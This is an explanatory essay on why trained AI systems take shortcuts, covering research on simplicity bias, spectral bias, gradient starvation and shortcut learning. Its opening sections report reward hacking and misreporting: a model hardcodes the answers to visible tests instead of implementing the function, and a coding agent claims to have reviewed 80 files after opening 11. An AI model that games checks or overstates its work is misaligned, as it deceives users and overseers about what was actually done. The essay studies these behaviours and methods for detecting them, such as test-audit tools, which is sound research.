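# Where a preference for cheap shortcuts comes from in trained AI systems

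## What makes a shortcut cheap

Trained AI systems often do less than people asked of them. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a coding agent that reported going through 80 files after opening 11. Users tend to call this laziness, as if it had a single cause, but the way these systems learn offers several possible causes, and not all of them predict the same behaviour. We need to know what a system could save by doing less before we can ask which cause is at work.

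Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe an unusually clear case of a shortcut in *Countdown-Code*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on arithmetic puzzles and then gave it ordinary programming exercises. The model could see up to three of the tests that would check its code, but not the rest. One exercise asked for a function named sum_squares that had to work on any list of numbers. The two visible tests expected 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and 14 for the list 1, 4, 9. The model wrote a function that passed both tests by returning 6 or 14 when it was given the matching list, and 0 for any other input.

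In a slightly larger, invented version of this task, an agent (a language model that can read files and write and run code) has to write a function that counts the prime numbers below n. The agent can read the six tests for the function, which check that it returns 4 for n = 10, 8 for 20, 15 for 50, 25 for 100, 168 for 1,000 and 78,498 for 1,000,000. It can implement the function by looking for divisors of each number below n and counting the primes, or it can list the six pairs and return whichever answer matches. Both versions pass. Implementing the function is the *intended solution*, what the designers wanted the system to do. Returning the listed answers is a *shortcut*, a solution that scores well in training with little work but is not the one the designers intended.

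### How training arrives at a solution

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called *weights*. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) treats such networks as programs with parameters, where people choose the form of the calculation and training on data determines the weights. This means that nobody writes the rule a network uses to turn pixels into the word "cow".

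To train a network, engineers choose a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its output is. *Gradient descent* then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

w_new = w − η · dL/dw

Here L is the loss and η is the step size. Take a network with a single weight w that multiplies its input. With w = 1 and an input of 2, the output is 2. If the right answer is 6, the squared error is 16 and the slope of the loss is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 2.6. The output rises to 5.2 and the loss falls to 0.64. Training a large network repeats this for billions of weights over many examples. The formula contains only the error, with no term for how long a route the network took to its output.

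A language model is a network that predicts text one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, draws one, appends it and repeats. In the first stage of training, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that really came next. Many models also write a *chain of thought*, text in which they work through a problem before giving the answer. Khalifa and colleagues' prompt asked for one. Each new token takes another pass through the network, so a longer chain of thought uses more computation.

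*Reinforcement learning* does not require correct text for the model to imitate. The model makes attempts, a grader gives each one a number, called the *reward*, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. The model's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick the next token. In the puzzle training, Khalifa and colleagues sampled eight attempts at a time. An attempt received 1 if the test file returned True and 0 if it did not, plus a basic reward for correct formatting. Their algorithm compares attempts at the same puzzle. If two of the eight pass, the tokens in those two become more probable and the tokens in the six failures become less probable. If all eight receive the same reward, the comparison does not change the policy.

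In this set-up, both solutions to the prime-counting task earn a reward of 1. When a model favours the shortcut, researchers call it *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score from the grader without doing the intended task. Since the rewards are equal, something else must favour the shortcut, and the obvious place to look is the resources it requires.

### Finding, storing and running

A shortcut can be "cheap" in three ways. It can be easy to find, meaning the system learns it with little data, training or trial and error. It can be small to store, meaning it takes up few bits or little weight in the network. It can also need little computation, or few tokens or steps, each time it runs. People don't distinguish between these when they call a solution "easy" or "simple", but in the six-test task a solution can be cheap in one way and not in another.

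| | Implement the prime counter | Return the six listed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Takes an attempt with a correct algorithm: likely for primes, rare for a hard function | Takes an attempt that copies the expected values from the tests: much the same for any function |
| Storing | A few lines of code, however many tests there are | One entry per test |
| Running | Grows with n: millions of divisions for n = 1,000,000 | A handful of comparisons for any n |

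A solution is easier to find when the model already tends to write it. If one attempt in ten implements the function correctly, a batch of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one success, but if only one in a thousand does, the chance is under 1%. Making the function harder lowers the chance of finding the intended solution and leaves the chance of finding one that copies the answers about the same.

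A program that runs quickly can take more space to store. The six pairs amount to a lookup table, which is about as fast as a program can be because it only has to find the right entry. But the table grows with every case it has to cover. With six tests, it takes up roughly the same space as the prime counter. With six thousand, it is a thousand times longer, while the prime counter stays the same size. Whether the shortcut is also the "simple" solution therefore depends on how many cases training contains.

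Theorists have a way to put both costs on one scale. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, it sets no limit on how long that program may run. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, counts length and running time together. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the formula:

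Kt(x) = min over p of { length(p) + log time(p) : U(p) = x }

Here x is the data, p a program, and U the machine that runs it. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the program. Running for a million steps therefore adds about 20 bits, and running for a billion adds about 30, which is less than four characters of ordinary text. With this weighting, a slow, short prime counter easily beats a long table. If the penalty grew with every step instead of every doubling, the table could win. Mathematics doesn't determine how to weigh running time against program length, and there is no reason to expect gradient descent to follow Levin's weighting.

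The comparison so far ranks the code that the agent writes, but training changes the agent itself, and ranking policies can give the opposite result. A policy that implements whatever function a task requires needs a great deal of programming knowledge in its weights. A policy that reads the tests and returns the expected values needs one rule, which fits every task of this type. So a shortcut that makes the program longer can still be the simpler policy. It also uses fewer tokens, since copying six numbers takes less text than working out an algorithm in a chain of thought.

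It is less clear how much this compactness favours the shortcut. A model trained on millions of programs already stores the knowledge it needs for the intended solution, so using that knowledge adds little complexity. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that once a network represents a concept such as honesty for other purposes, making that concept a goal may take very few additional parameters.

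### Why a network does not tire

People find mental effort unpleasant in itself. Patzelt, Kool and colleagues (2019), in *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, call this the law of least mental effort, meaning that the brain avoids decisions that demand more thought when everything else is equal. *Need for cognition moderates the relief of avoiding cognitive effort* describes experiments in which participants preferred the less demanding option even when the experimenters matched the options for time and likelihood of error. In another study, people accepted physical pain to avoid mental effort.

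A network has no built-in counterpart to human fatigue. Its weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use it, and producing a comma takes nearly the same amount of computation as producing the last digit of a hard sum, apart from the extra computation needed to process a longer text. A model may well do worse late in a long session because it is working from a longer and messier text, but the next session starts from the same weights.

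Agents do not seem to limit their computation on their own, either. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares how much computation agents use at different effort settings, which many models offer. Token use rose with the setting even on tasks that the model had already solved at low effort. The setting behaved like a fixed multiplier on computation, whereas an agent that saved work wherever it could would have treated a high setting as an upper limit and used few tokens on easy tasks. Turning reasoning off did not reliably save much computation, because the agents then took longer sequences of actions.

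The amount of computation a network uses therefore shapes what it does only if something makes that amount matter. Training can do this through the score. A *length penalty*, for instance, lowers the reward for longer outputs. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post on ways to favour fast-running solutions, suggests adding penalties to the loss for the network's size, its average number of computations per task, or the depth of the circuit it implements.

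Training data can also teach a model to take shortcuts. People tire and write "and so on", and a network that learns to predict their text learns to write it too. Human graders add their own preferences. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that graders had favoured longer answers and that developers then pushed models towards concision to limit costs. When the push goes too far, he said, models do less than users asked without saying so. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likewise pointed to economic pressure to solve problems with little computation. Both are informed opinions about commercial training, but neither comes with a measurement.

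Finally, the architecture fixes the number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps a network can perform in a single pass. If a solution needs more steps, the network has to spread it over several tokens or use a shorter solution instead.

Carlsmith separates two ways in which the resources a solution uses can affect the outcome of training. Wasteful use may lower reward, because computation used for one thing is not available for another. Or resource use may act as an extra criterion, so that training prefers the faster or smaller of two solutions that score equally well. The distinction affects which shortcuts we should expect. If resource use matters only through reward, training won't favor a shortcut for saving computation the model had no other use for.

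The effect can also be too small to notice. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some later goal, and so needs extra reasoning to decide to behave. If that takes ten steps out of 10,000, it uses 0.1% of the computation. Having a simpler goal might save the model 0.0001% of its parameters, on a deliberately generous estimate. The extra computation would then far outweigh the saving in parameters. But Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, and he thinks that both differences could be too small to affect the outcome of training, where the choice of when to stop a run may matter more than either.

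### Corner-cutting and effort aversion

*Corner-cutting* is visible behaviour in which a system does less than someone asked, whatever the cause. *Effort aversion* is a learned disposition to avoid demanding work even when doing it would earn as much or more reward. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses "lazy training" for something unrelated, a regime in which a network's weights hardly move and it behaves like a linear approximation of its starting state.

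An auditor can establish that an agent cut corners by examining its work. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, looks for values that appear in both the agent's code and the tests, then slightly changes a suspicious input. For example, if the new input asks for the number of primes below 60, a program that counts primes returns 17, while one that only stores a list of six answers has no entry for 60. The agent's remarks about just making the test pass count only as supporting evidence.

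Telling a shortcut from a bug still takes some judgement, because code can also fail new inputs through an ordinary mistake. In one exercise that Khalifa and colleagues discuss, the model wrote a general sorting procedure but did not set the first element to 1. The code passed the visible tests and would probably fail others, and they class it as a bug. When they compared an AI judge's verdicts on such cases with human labels, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

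Effort aversion is harder to establish. The model that returned 6 and 14 may never have found the right algorithm, or it may have found it and learned that copying earns just as much reward. It may also avoid the work even when doing it earns more reward, and only this would be effort aversion. To distinguish these explanations, one would need to take a model that can do the task and give it a choice in which doing the task in full earns at least as much reward as the shortcut.

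In the closest experiment, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 language models chose between a task and a version exactly twice as long, then had to do the one they chose. Either choice was legitimate, so picking the short version was not cutting corners. Half the task types were tedious, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, and half were creative, such as writing crossword clues. The models usually chose the short version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same output length. This gap was larger in more capable models. The trend was clear among the nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) but less certain among the nine that do not (0.58, which could be chance). A later study, *Social Priors* (2026), calls tedium the largest known preference in this literature.

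This is a disposition, but it does not look like a general aversion to using more tokens. If the number of tokens drove the choice, creative tasks would show the same pattern, but among the reasoning models part of the gap came from choosing longer creative tasks. Wang and colleagues attached no reward to either option, so their result does not show whether a model would give up reward to avoid tedium. They also had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they could not tell which stage produced the preference.

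## Why neural networks favour simple functions

A network with many weights can usually fit its training data in an enormous number of ways. For example, seven on-off switches have 128 combinations of settings. If each combination has a correct answer, yes or no, there are 2^128 possible functions, meaning complete lists of answers. A network that has learned the answers for 64 combinations could answer the other 64 in 2^64 ways, about 2 × 10^19. Almost all of these are no better than guessing, yet trained networks do much better when the correct answers follow a regular rule. Researchers attribute this to *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions sooner or more often than complex ones that fit equally well.

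The bias towards simple functions helps when the intended solution is simple, but it favours a shortcut if one fits the training data and is even simpler. One of the two main explanations for the bias is that simple functions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them. The other is that gradient descent reaches simple patterns earlier. "Simple" means something different in each explanation, so they can predict different shortcuts.

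### Counting the settings of the weights

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks before any training. Their main example had seven on-off inputs, two layers of 40 units each and a single on-off output. They filled it with random weights up to ten billion times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions appeared far more often than others, and the common ones were all simple. The probabilities closely followed a pattern in which the most common function appears about once in 89 draws, the second most common half as often, and the third a third as often. If all functions had been equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice.

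The reason is easiest to see in the function that always outputs "no". If the last step of the calculation subtracts a large enough number, the output is "no" whatever the other weights are, so a vast number of settings produce this function. An irregular list of answers requires many weights to have suitable values at once, so fewer settings produce it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues took a general bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions, and applied it to networks:

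P(f) ≲ 2^−(a·K(f) + b)

- P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f.
- K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. Nobody can compute the true value, so they wrote the 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and measured how well a compression method (Lempel-Ziv) could shorten it.
- a and b are constants that depend on the network and on the complexity measure, but are the same for every function.
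- ≲ means that the right-hand side is an approximate ceiling.

If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the ceiling, and ten extra bits lower it about a thousandfold. Complex functions therefore have to be rare, but a particular simple function may be rare too, because the ceiling is only an upper limit. The mathematics gives the form a bias will take if the map from weights to functions meets certain conditions, such as having a short description and sending many weight settings to the same function. It doesn't prove that a network has any bias. The evidence that real networks have a large bias comes from the sampling.

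Training doesn't draw weights at random, so Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often training found each function with an estimate of how often random weights would produce it, counting only functions that fit the training data. The two agreed closely, with some scatter. They used variants of gradient descent because the plain version did not fit the data. The agreement was much worse when they assumed a narrower spread of random weights.

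Another weakness was that nobody could reduce the bias and observe the effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used networks whose units have an S-shaped output curve called tanh, because a wider spread of initial weights in such networks makes the function more erratic and weakens the bias. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. Networks with a weaker bias made many more errors when the correct function was simple, but all the networks did badly when it was very complex.

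Even in the weakly biased networks, Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Complex functions still dominated as a group, because the number of functions grows with complexity. There are roughly a billion times as many functions at 50 bits as at 20, so each one has to be a billion times less probable for the two groups to be equally likely. In the strongly biased networks, the drop in probability nearly cancelled the growth in number. Simple and complex functions were then about equally likely as groups, so the training data could determine which kind the network learned.

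Even so, the function that the strongly biased networks found most often was typically simpler than the correct one. Sixty-four examples can be too few to rule out an oversimplified rule.

More examples can remove such a rule if it sometimes fails on them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) give a formula for this in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, a preprint of the same work. After training on m examples, the probability of a function f is roughly proportional to P(f) · (1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of all inputs on which it is wrong. Suppose a shortcut is 20 bits simpler than the intended solution, which makes it about a million times more probable before training (with a = 1). About 130 examples cancel this advantage if the shortcut is wrong on 10% of inputs, and about 1,400 if it is wrong on 1%. If it never fails on the training data, as when every cow stands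 on grass, more data of the same kind will never cancel the advantage.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar prediction by treating learning as compression. The learner minimises the combined length of a description of its rule and a description of whatever the rule fails to predict. A crude rule gives the shortest total when there is little data, but its errors add up as the data grows, until a more complex rule gives a shorter total. On a partly synthetic benchmark, neural networks given more data changed which features they relied on in the same order as an ideal compressor.

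### Strong patterns come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) give the clearest form of the explanation from training speed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. They analysed a *linear* network with one hidden layer between the input and the output. Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Such a network can't compute anything that a single layer of weights couldn't, but having two layers of weights changes how it learns.

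The relation between inputs and outputs in the training data can be split into independent patterns, each with a strength s that measures how closely its inputs and outputs go together. In the simplest case the network handles a pattern with two weights, a leading into the hidden layer and b leading out of it. It has learned the pattern when the product u = ab equals s. Gradient descent changes a in proportion to b(s − ab), and b in proportion to a(s − ab). Each weight's change depends on the size of the other, so when both start near zero, both barely move at first. If they start out equal, the product obeys

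τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ sets the time scale and is larger for smaller training steps. At first u grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to s. Going from a small starting value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) · ln(s/ε), so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Take two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, both starting at 0.001. The strong one needs 2.67τ and the weak one 6.91τ. (The ratio is 2.6 instead of 3 because of the logarithm.) The full solution gives the share of each pattern that the network has learned along the way:

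| Time | Pattern of strength 3 | Pattern of strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 1% |
| 2τ | 98% | 5% |
| 3τ | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 4τ | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 5τ | over 99.9% | 96% |

Someone who stopped training at 2τ would have a network that knew the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one.

Depth creates this order. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) shows that a network with a single layer of weights learns every pattern at about the same time, because the formula for its learning time does not contain the factor 1/s. With the same starting values, the strong pattern would take 8.0τ and the weak one 6.9τ.

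In another example from the 2018 paper, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, such as moving, flying and having petals. It learns the broad difference between animals and plants first, because that accounts for more of the data than the difference between birds and fish. For a while it then becomes more likely to predict that salmon can fly, although no training example pairs salmon with flying, because it has learned to group the salmon with the canary but not yet what separates them. The error disappears with more training.

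"Simple" here means statistically strong. The network learns the animal–plant distinction early because many properties vary with it, regardless of how long the distinction takes to describe. A pattern can become stronger by being more common or more vivid in the data, without becoming shorter to describe. The linear theory therefore offers a natural explanation of why a network might learn background grass before the shape of a cow, although competition between features in real images depends on more than statistical strength.

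The exact solution holds only for a linear network with uncorrelated inputs and small initial weights. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a nonlinear network on the same task, but they expected the similarity to vary from problem to problem.

### Smooth functions before jagged ones

The strength of a pattern does not fully explain how early a nonlinear network learns it. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to reproduce a curve that was the sum of ten sine waves. The slowest wave completed 5 cycles over the range of inputs and the fastest completed 50. The network learned the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as tall as the slowest and learning it would have removed far more of the error. Rahaman and colleagues call this *spectral bias*, meaning that networks learn low frequencies,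 which vary gradually with the input, before high ones.

They then added small random changes to the weights of trained networks. The high frequencies broke down first, which suggests that they need precisely coordinated weights and that few settings produce them. So the functions that networks learn late are also the ones that take up little of the weight space.

Spectral bias can keep a network from fitting noise early in training. Rahaman and colleagues added a rapidly varying error to the labels of handwritten digits and trained a network only on these noisy labels. The network's output matched the true labels most closely around the 200th training step, then began to fit the noise. The bias delayed the learning of the more complex function but didn't prevent it, so the result depended on when training stopped.

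### Changing the activation function

Much of this depends on the *activation function*, which each unit applies to its weighted sum of inputs before passing the result on. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) compares ReLU with a "Hat" function, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 and stays there.

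A ReLU unit affects the output for every input beyond its threshold, while a Hat unit affects it only over a short range of inputs. Hong and colleagues proved that, in a simplified one-layer ReLU network, the gap in learning speed between the smoothest and most jagged components grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so ten times as many units make the gap about 10,000 times as large. With suitably scaled Hat units, the gap stays bounded however many units there are. In their experiments on sums of sine waves, ReLU and tanh networks learned the slow waves first, but Hat networks did not.

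Hong and colleagues chose their activation function from theory, whereas Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learned theirs from data in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They represented the function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the points to improve the network's accuracy on held-out data. Each round began with fresh weights, so the resulting function had to work for new networks as well.

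On standard image classification, learned activation functions improved very little on ReLU. A search that started from ReLU arrived at something close to GeLU, a smoothed version that engineers already use. But when networks had to output the label as a number for the same images, the learned activation functions clearly improved performance, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In tests of shortcut learning, different learned activation functions led networks to use different features of the same images. A network's preference for a particular shortcut therefore depends partly on its design, and engineers can change it.

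### Architecture or gradient descent?

Researchers disagree about how much of simplicity bias comes from the architecture, including the activation function, and how much from gradient descent. The best evidence for architecture is that Valle Pérez and colleagues saw the bias in untrained networks with random weights, where gradient descent cannot have caused it. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) also recounts experiments in which Chiang and colleagues trained networks without gradients and reached test accuracies comparable to those of gradient descent.

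Changing only the training method can change which feature a network uses. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a faster method that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used. Muon makes each update about equally large in every direction the gradient covers. In the linear theory, a simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first, with a pattern of strength s taking time proportional to √s. The pattern of strength 3 would then take about 1.7 times as long as the pattern of strength 1, whereas under gradient descent it would take well under half as long.

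Dragutinović and colleagues compared gradient descent with Muon on images of handwritten digits, to which they had added one bright pixel whose position also indicated the digit. The network relied more on the digit's shape when trained with gradient descent and more on the pixel when trained with Muon, although the network design and the images were the same. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, gradient descent went from doing better than Muon to doing worse. So a training method without this form of simplicity bias, such as Muon, can still produce a shortcut, while a method with the bias, such as gradient descent, produces whichever solution is stronger in the data.

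In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a network's initial bias remains after training. They varied the scale of the initial weights in an image classifier. With small-step gradient descent, every version learned at least 99.5% of the training labels, but accuracy on new images ranged from 58.6% to 85.0% depending on the initial scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left this range almost unchanged. The difference was 4.3 percentage points with Adam, another common training method, and zero with a well-tuned gradient descent recipe that used larger steps and weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights).

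These results limit what we can conclude from the tanh experiments. Mingard and colleagues varied the bias toward simple functions by changing the scale of the initial weights. Their image experiments used a step size of 0.001, the same small value at which the initial scale kept its effect in Das and colleagues' experiments. A modern training recipe might have erased much of the difference, but the two studies used different types of network and nobody has tested this directly.

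The evidence is consistent with architecture and training playing different roles. Architecture makes most of the 2^64 irregular functions so improbable that training hardly ever finds them. Mingard and colleagues set out to answer only why large networks generalise at all, and they leave open what gradient descent and tuning add. But a digit and a bright pixel are both regular features, so ruling out irregular functions does not determine which one a network will use. Whether a network learns a shortcut may depend more on the training method and the strength of each feature in the data than on the architecture's general preference for simplicity.

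### Several meanings of "simple"

These findings are harder to apply because the measures of simplicity don't fully agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several on the same functions and found them correlated but not interchangeable. Entropy, for example, depends only on the balance of zeros and ones, so by that measure the string 10101010 is as complex as possible, even though a compression method shortens it easily. Strength and frequency can also conflict, as the tall, fast sine waves showed.

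Simplicity bias is harder to measure in larger models. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output changes as one input is gradually blended into another. In their small networks, this agreed closely with a measure based on frequencies. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted Teney's measure to CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They smoothed one model's activation functions in steps, which should strengthen its simplicity bias, but the adapted measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. A new measure, which divides the model's sensitivity to coarse image detail by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues point out that the older measure cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs.

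Measures of simplicity differ most sharply on parity, the rule "answer yes if an odd number of switches are on". The rule has a very short description, but measures based on sensitivity rate it as extremely complex because flipping any switch changes the answer. Networks tend to behave as the sensitivity measures predict. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reviews work on parity, including a proof by Shoshani and Shamir that training networks with one hidden layer fails on such rules, with difficulty growing exponentially in the number of switches involved. Other researchers have found special distributions of inputs from which networks do learn parity. A rule with a very short description can therefore be among the hardest for a network to learn, and networks may learn a much longer rule early if it is smooth or strongly present in the data.

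## How an easy feature crowds out the intended one

In most photographs of cows, a network can identify the animal by its shape or by the grass around it. It could use both, but networks often learn the easier feature and then almost nothing of the other. Researchers use the term *shortcut learning* for relying on a superficial feature that predicts the answer in training but fails elsewhere.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort the rules a network might learn according to which data they work on. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but not on new examples of the same kind. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data change systematically. The intended solution still works after such a change.

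In one demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the picture, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the answer. Nothing in the training data showed that the network was supposed to use shape. In a real case, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

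The usual way of testing a network misses such shortcuts. Engineers set aside a random part of the data for testing, so the shortcut works as well there as in training. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) describes this problem in fake-news and sarcasm detectors that relied on text length. It recommends testing on a second dataset and on texts of similar length.

Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning with the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, the observation that speakers tend to save effort, for instance by saying "plane" for "airplane". The comparison gives the pattern a name but doesn't explain it, and the researchers add that what counts as easy for a network depends on its architecture, training data, loss and training method.

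### Two early experiments

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, joined handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection to small colour photographs from another, CIFAR-10. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck. A network trained on the photographs alone could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time.

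Four standard image networks trained on the joined images reached 100% accuracy using only the digits. When Shah and colleagues shuffled the photographs, so that a zero might appear with a truck, the networks' outputs hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits instead, performance fell to chance. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that the network again relied mainly on the digits in a version with all ten digits and all ten kinds of photograph.

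Relying on the digits did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, since the digits were the more reliable half. So Shah and colleagues also built artificial data in which the simplest feature gave the right answer only 95% of the time, while several more complex features were always right. The researchers measured complexity by how many straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on new data. They had fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a feature that had none. When trained without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

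The other early experiment, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), studied models trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, using MNLI, a collection of about 393,000 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models answered "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. They counted 2,158 training pairs that fitted this rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, so a model could handle them with another crude rule about the word "not".

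Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs, and the word-overlap rule gives the wrong answer on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". All four models did well on MNLI's own test and on the HANS pairs where the rule works. On the other pairs, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would give 50%. Three experts with linguistic training averaged 97% on a sample of HANS.

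The strongest model, BERT, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object. Yet earlier tests of grammar had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore think that BERT had already learned this distinction, but that MNLI did too little to train it to use the distinction in the task.

### Gradient starvation

A network can learn only one of two features even when both are present in its training data and it has the capacity to learn both. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, trace this to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) had introduced the term "gradient starvation" for a case in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

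With two possible answers, the loss on one example is

L = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where m is the network's score in favour of the right answer. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 5 means 99.3% confidence in the right answer. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this curve, which has size 1/(1 + e^m). The slope is 0.5 at a score of 0 and 0.0067 at a score of 5. An example that the network already gets right with confidence therefore has about one seventy-fifth of its original influence on the weights.

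Suppose the score for "cow" is the sum of a contribution from grass and a contribution from shape, and that grass is 20 times as easy to learn. In the simplest model, training then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start, both contributions are zero and the slope is large, so both grow, grass 20 times as fast.
2. The slope depends only on the total score. As grass raises the score, it shrinks the slope for shape as well.
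3. When the total reaches 5, grass accounts for 4.76 and shape for 0.24. The loss is close to zero and learning has nearly stopped.

Raising the contribution of shape to 2.5 would take more than 10^20 times as much training. Without that extra training, if the network is given an image of a cow on sand, and the sand counts against "cow" as strongly as grass counted for it, the score is −4.52 and the network gives "cow" a probability of 1%. If the backgrounds had been random in training, the network would have taken 21 times as long to reach a score of 5, but it would have used shape alone.

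The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues minimise squared error, and each pattern follows its own equation, so they learn a weak pattern late but still learn it. Under cross-entropy, by contrast, features that occur in the same examples share one error signal. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that in a very wide network with two such features, strengthening the stronger one lowers the network's final response to the weaker one. Their proof also assumes two classes and a penalty on large weights.

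The effect also appeared in an ordinary small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. At first the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the groups were moved slightly apart, so that a straight line could just pass between them, it used only the horizontal coordinate, even though its boundary then ran very close to the points. Neither longer training nor a different training method or architecture brought back the curve.

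Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to follow the arrows and get every position in the book right. They argue that learning the arrows is harmful only because training then doesn't push the network to learn chess, although the book contains all the information it would need. Starvation can also help by keeping a network from learning weak patterns that are only noise.

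### Predictivity and availability

The example assumed that grass was 20 times as easy as shape. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) investigate what makes one feature easier than another. They distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

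The researchers generated data with two features. The intended feature predicted the correct label 90% of the time, and the shortcut was equally or less accurate. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying it, so that it changed the input values more. Because the shortcut carried some information, some reliance on it was justified. The researchers therefore measured only how much more each network relied on it than the statistically best classifier for the same data, on a scale from −1 to 1.

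When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, and in one example the excess reliance was 0.53. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward it. Networks without a nonlinear activation function had little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced a clear bias.

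Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for wide two-layer ReLU networks: the network favours the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the two classes lie along it. μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. The network should therefore favour the less reliable feature once its amplification is about 24% greater than the other's. The rule gives only the direction of the bias, which may be tiny at that point. In their experiments on depth, Hermann and colleagues amplified the shortcut by a factor of 64.

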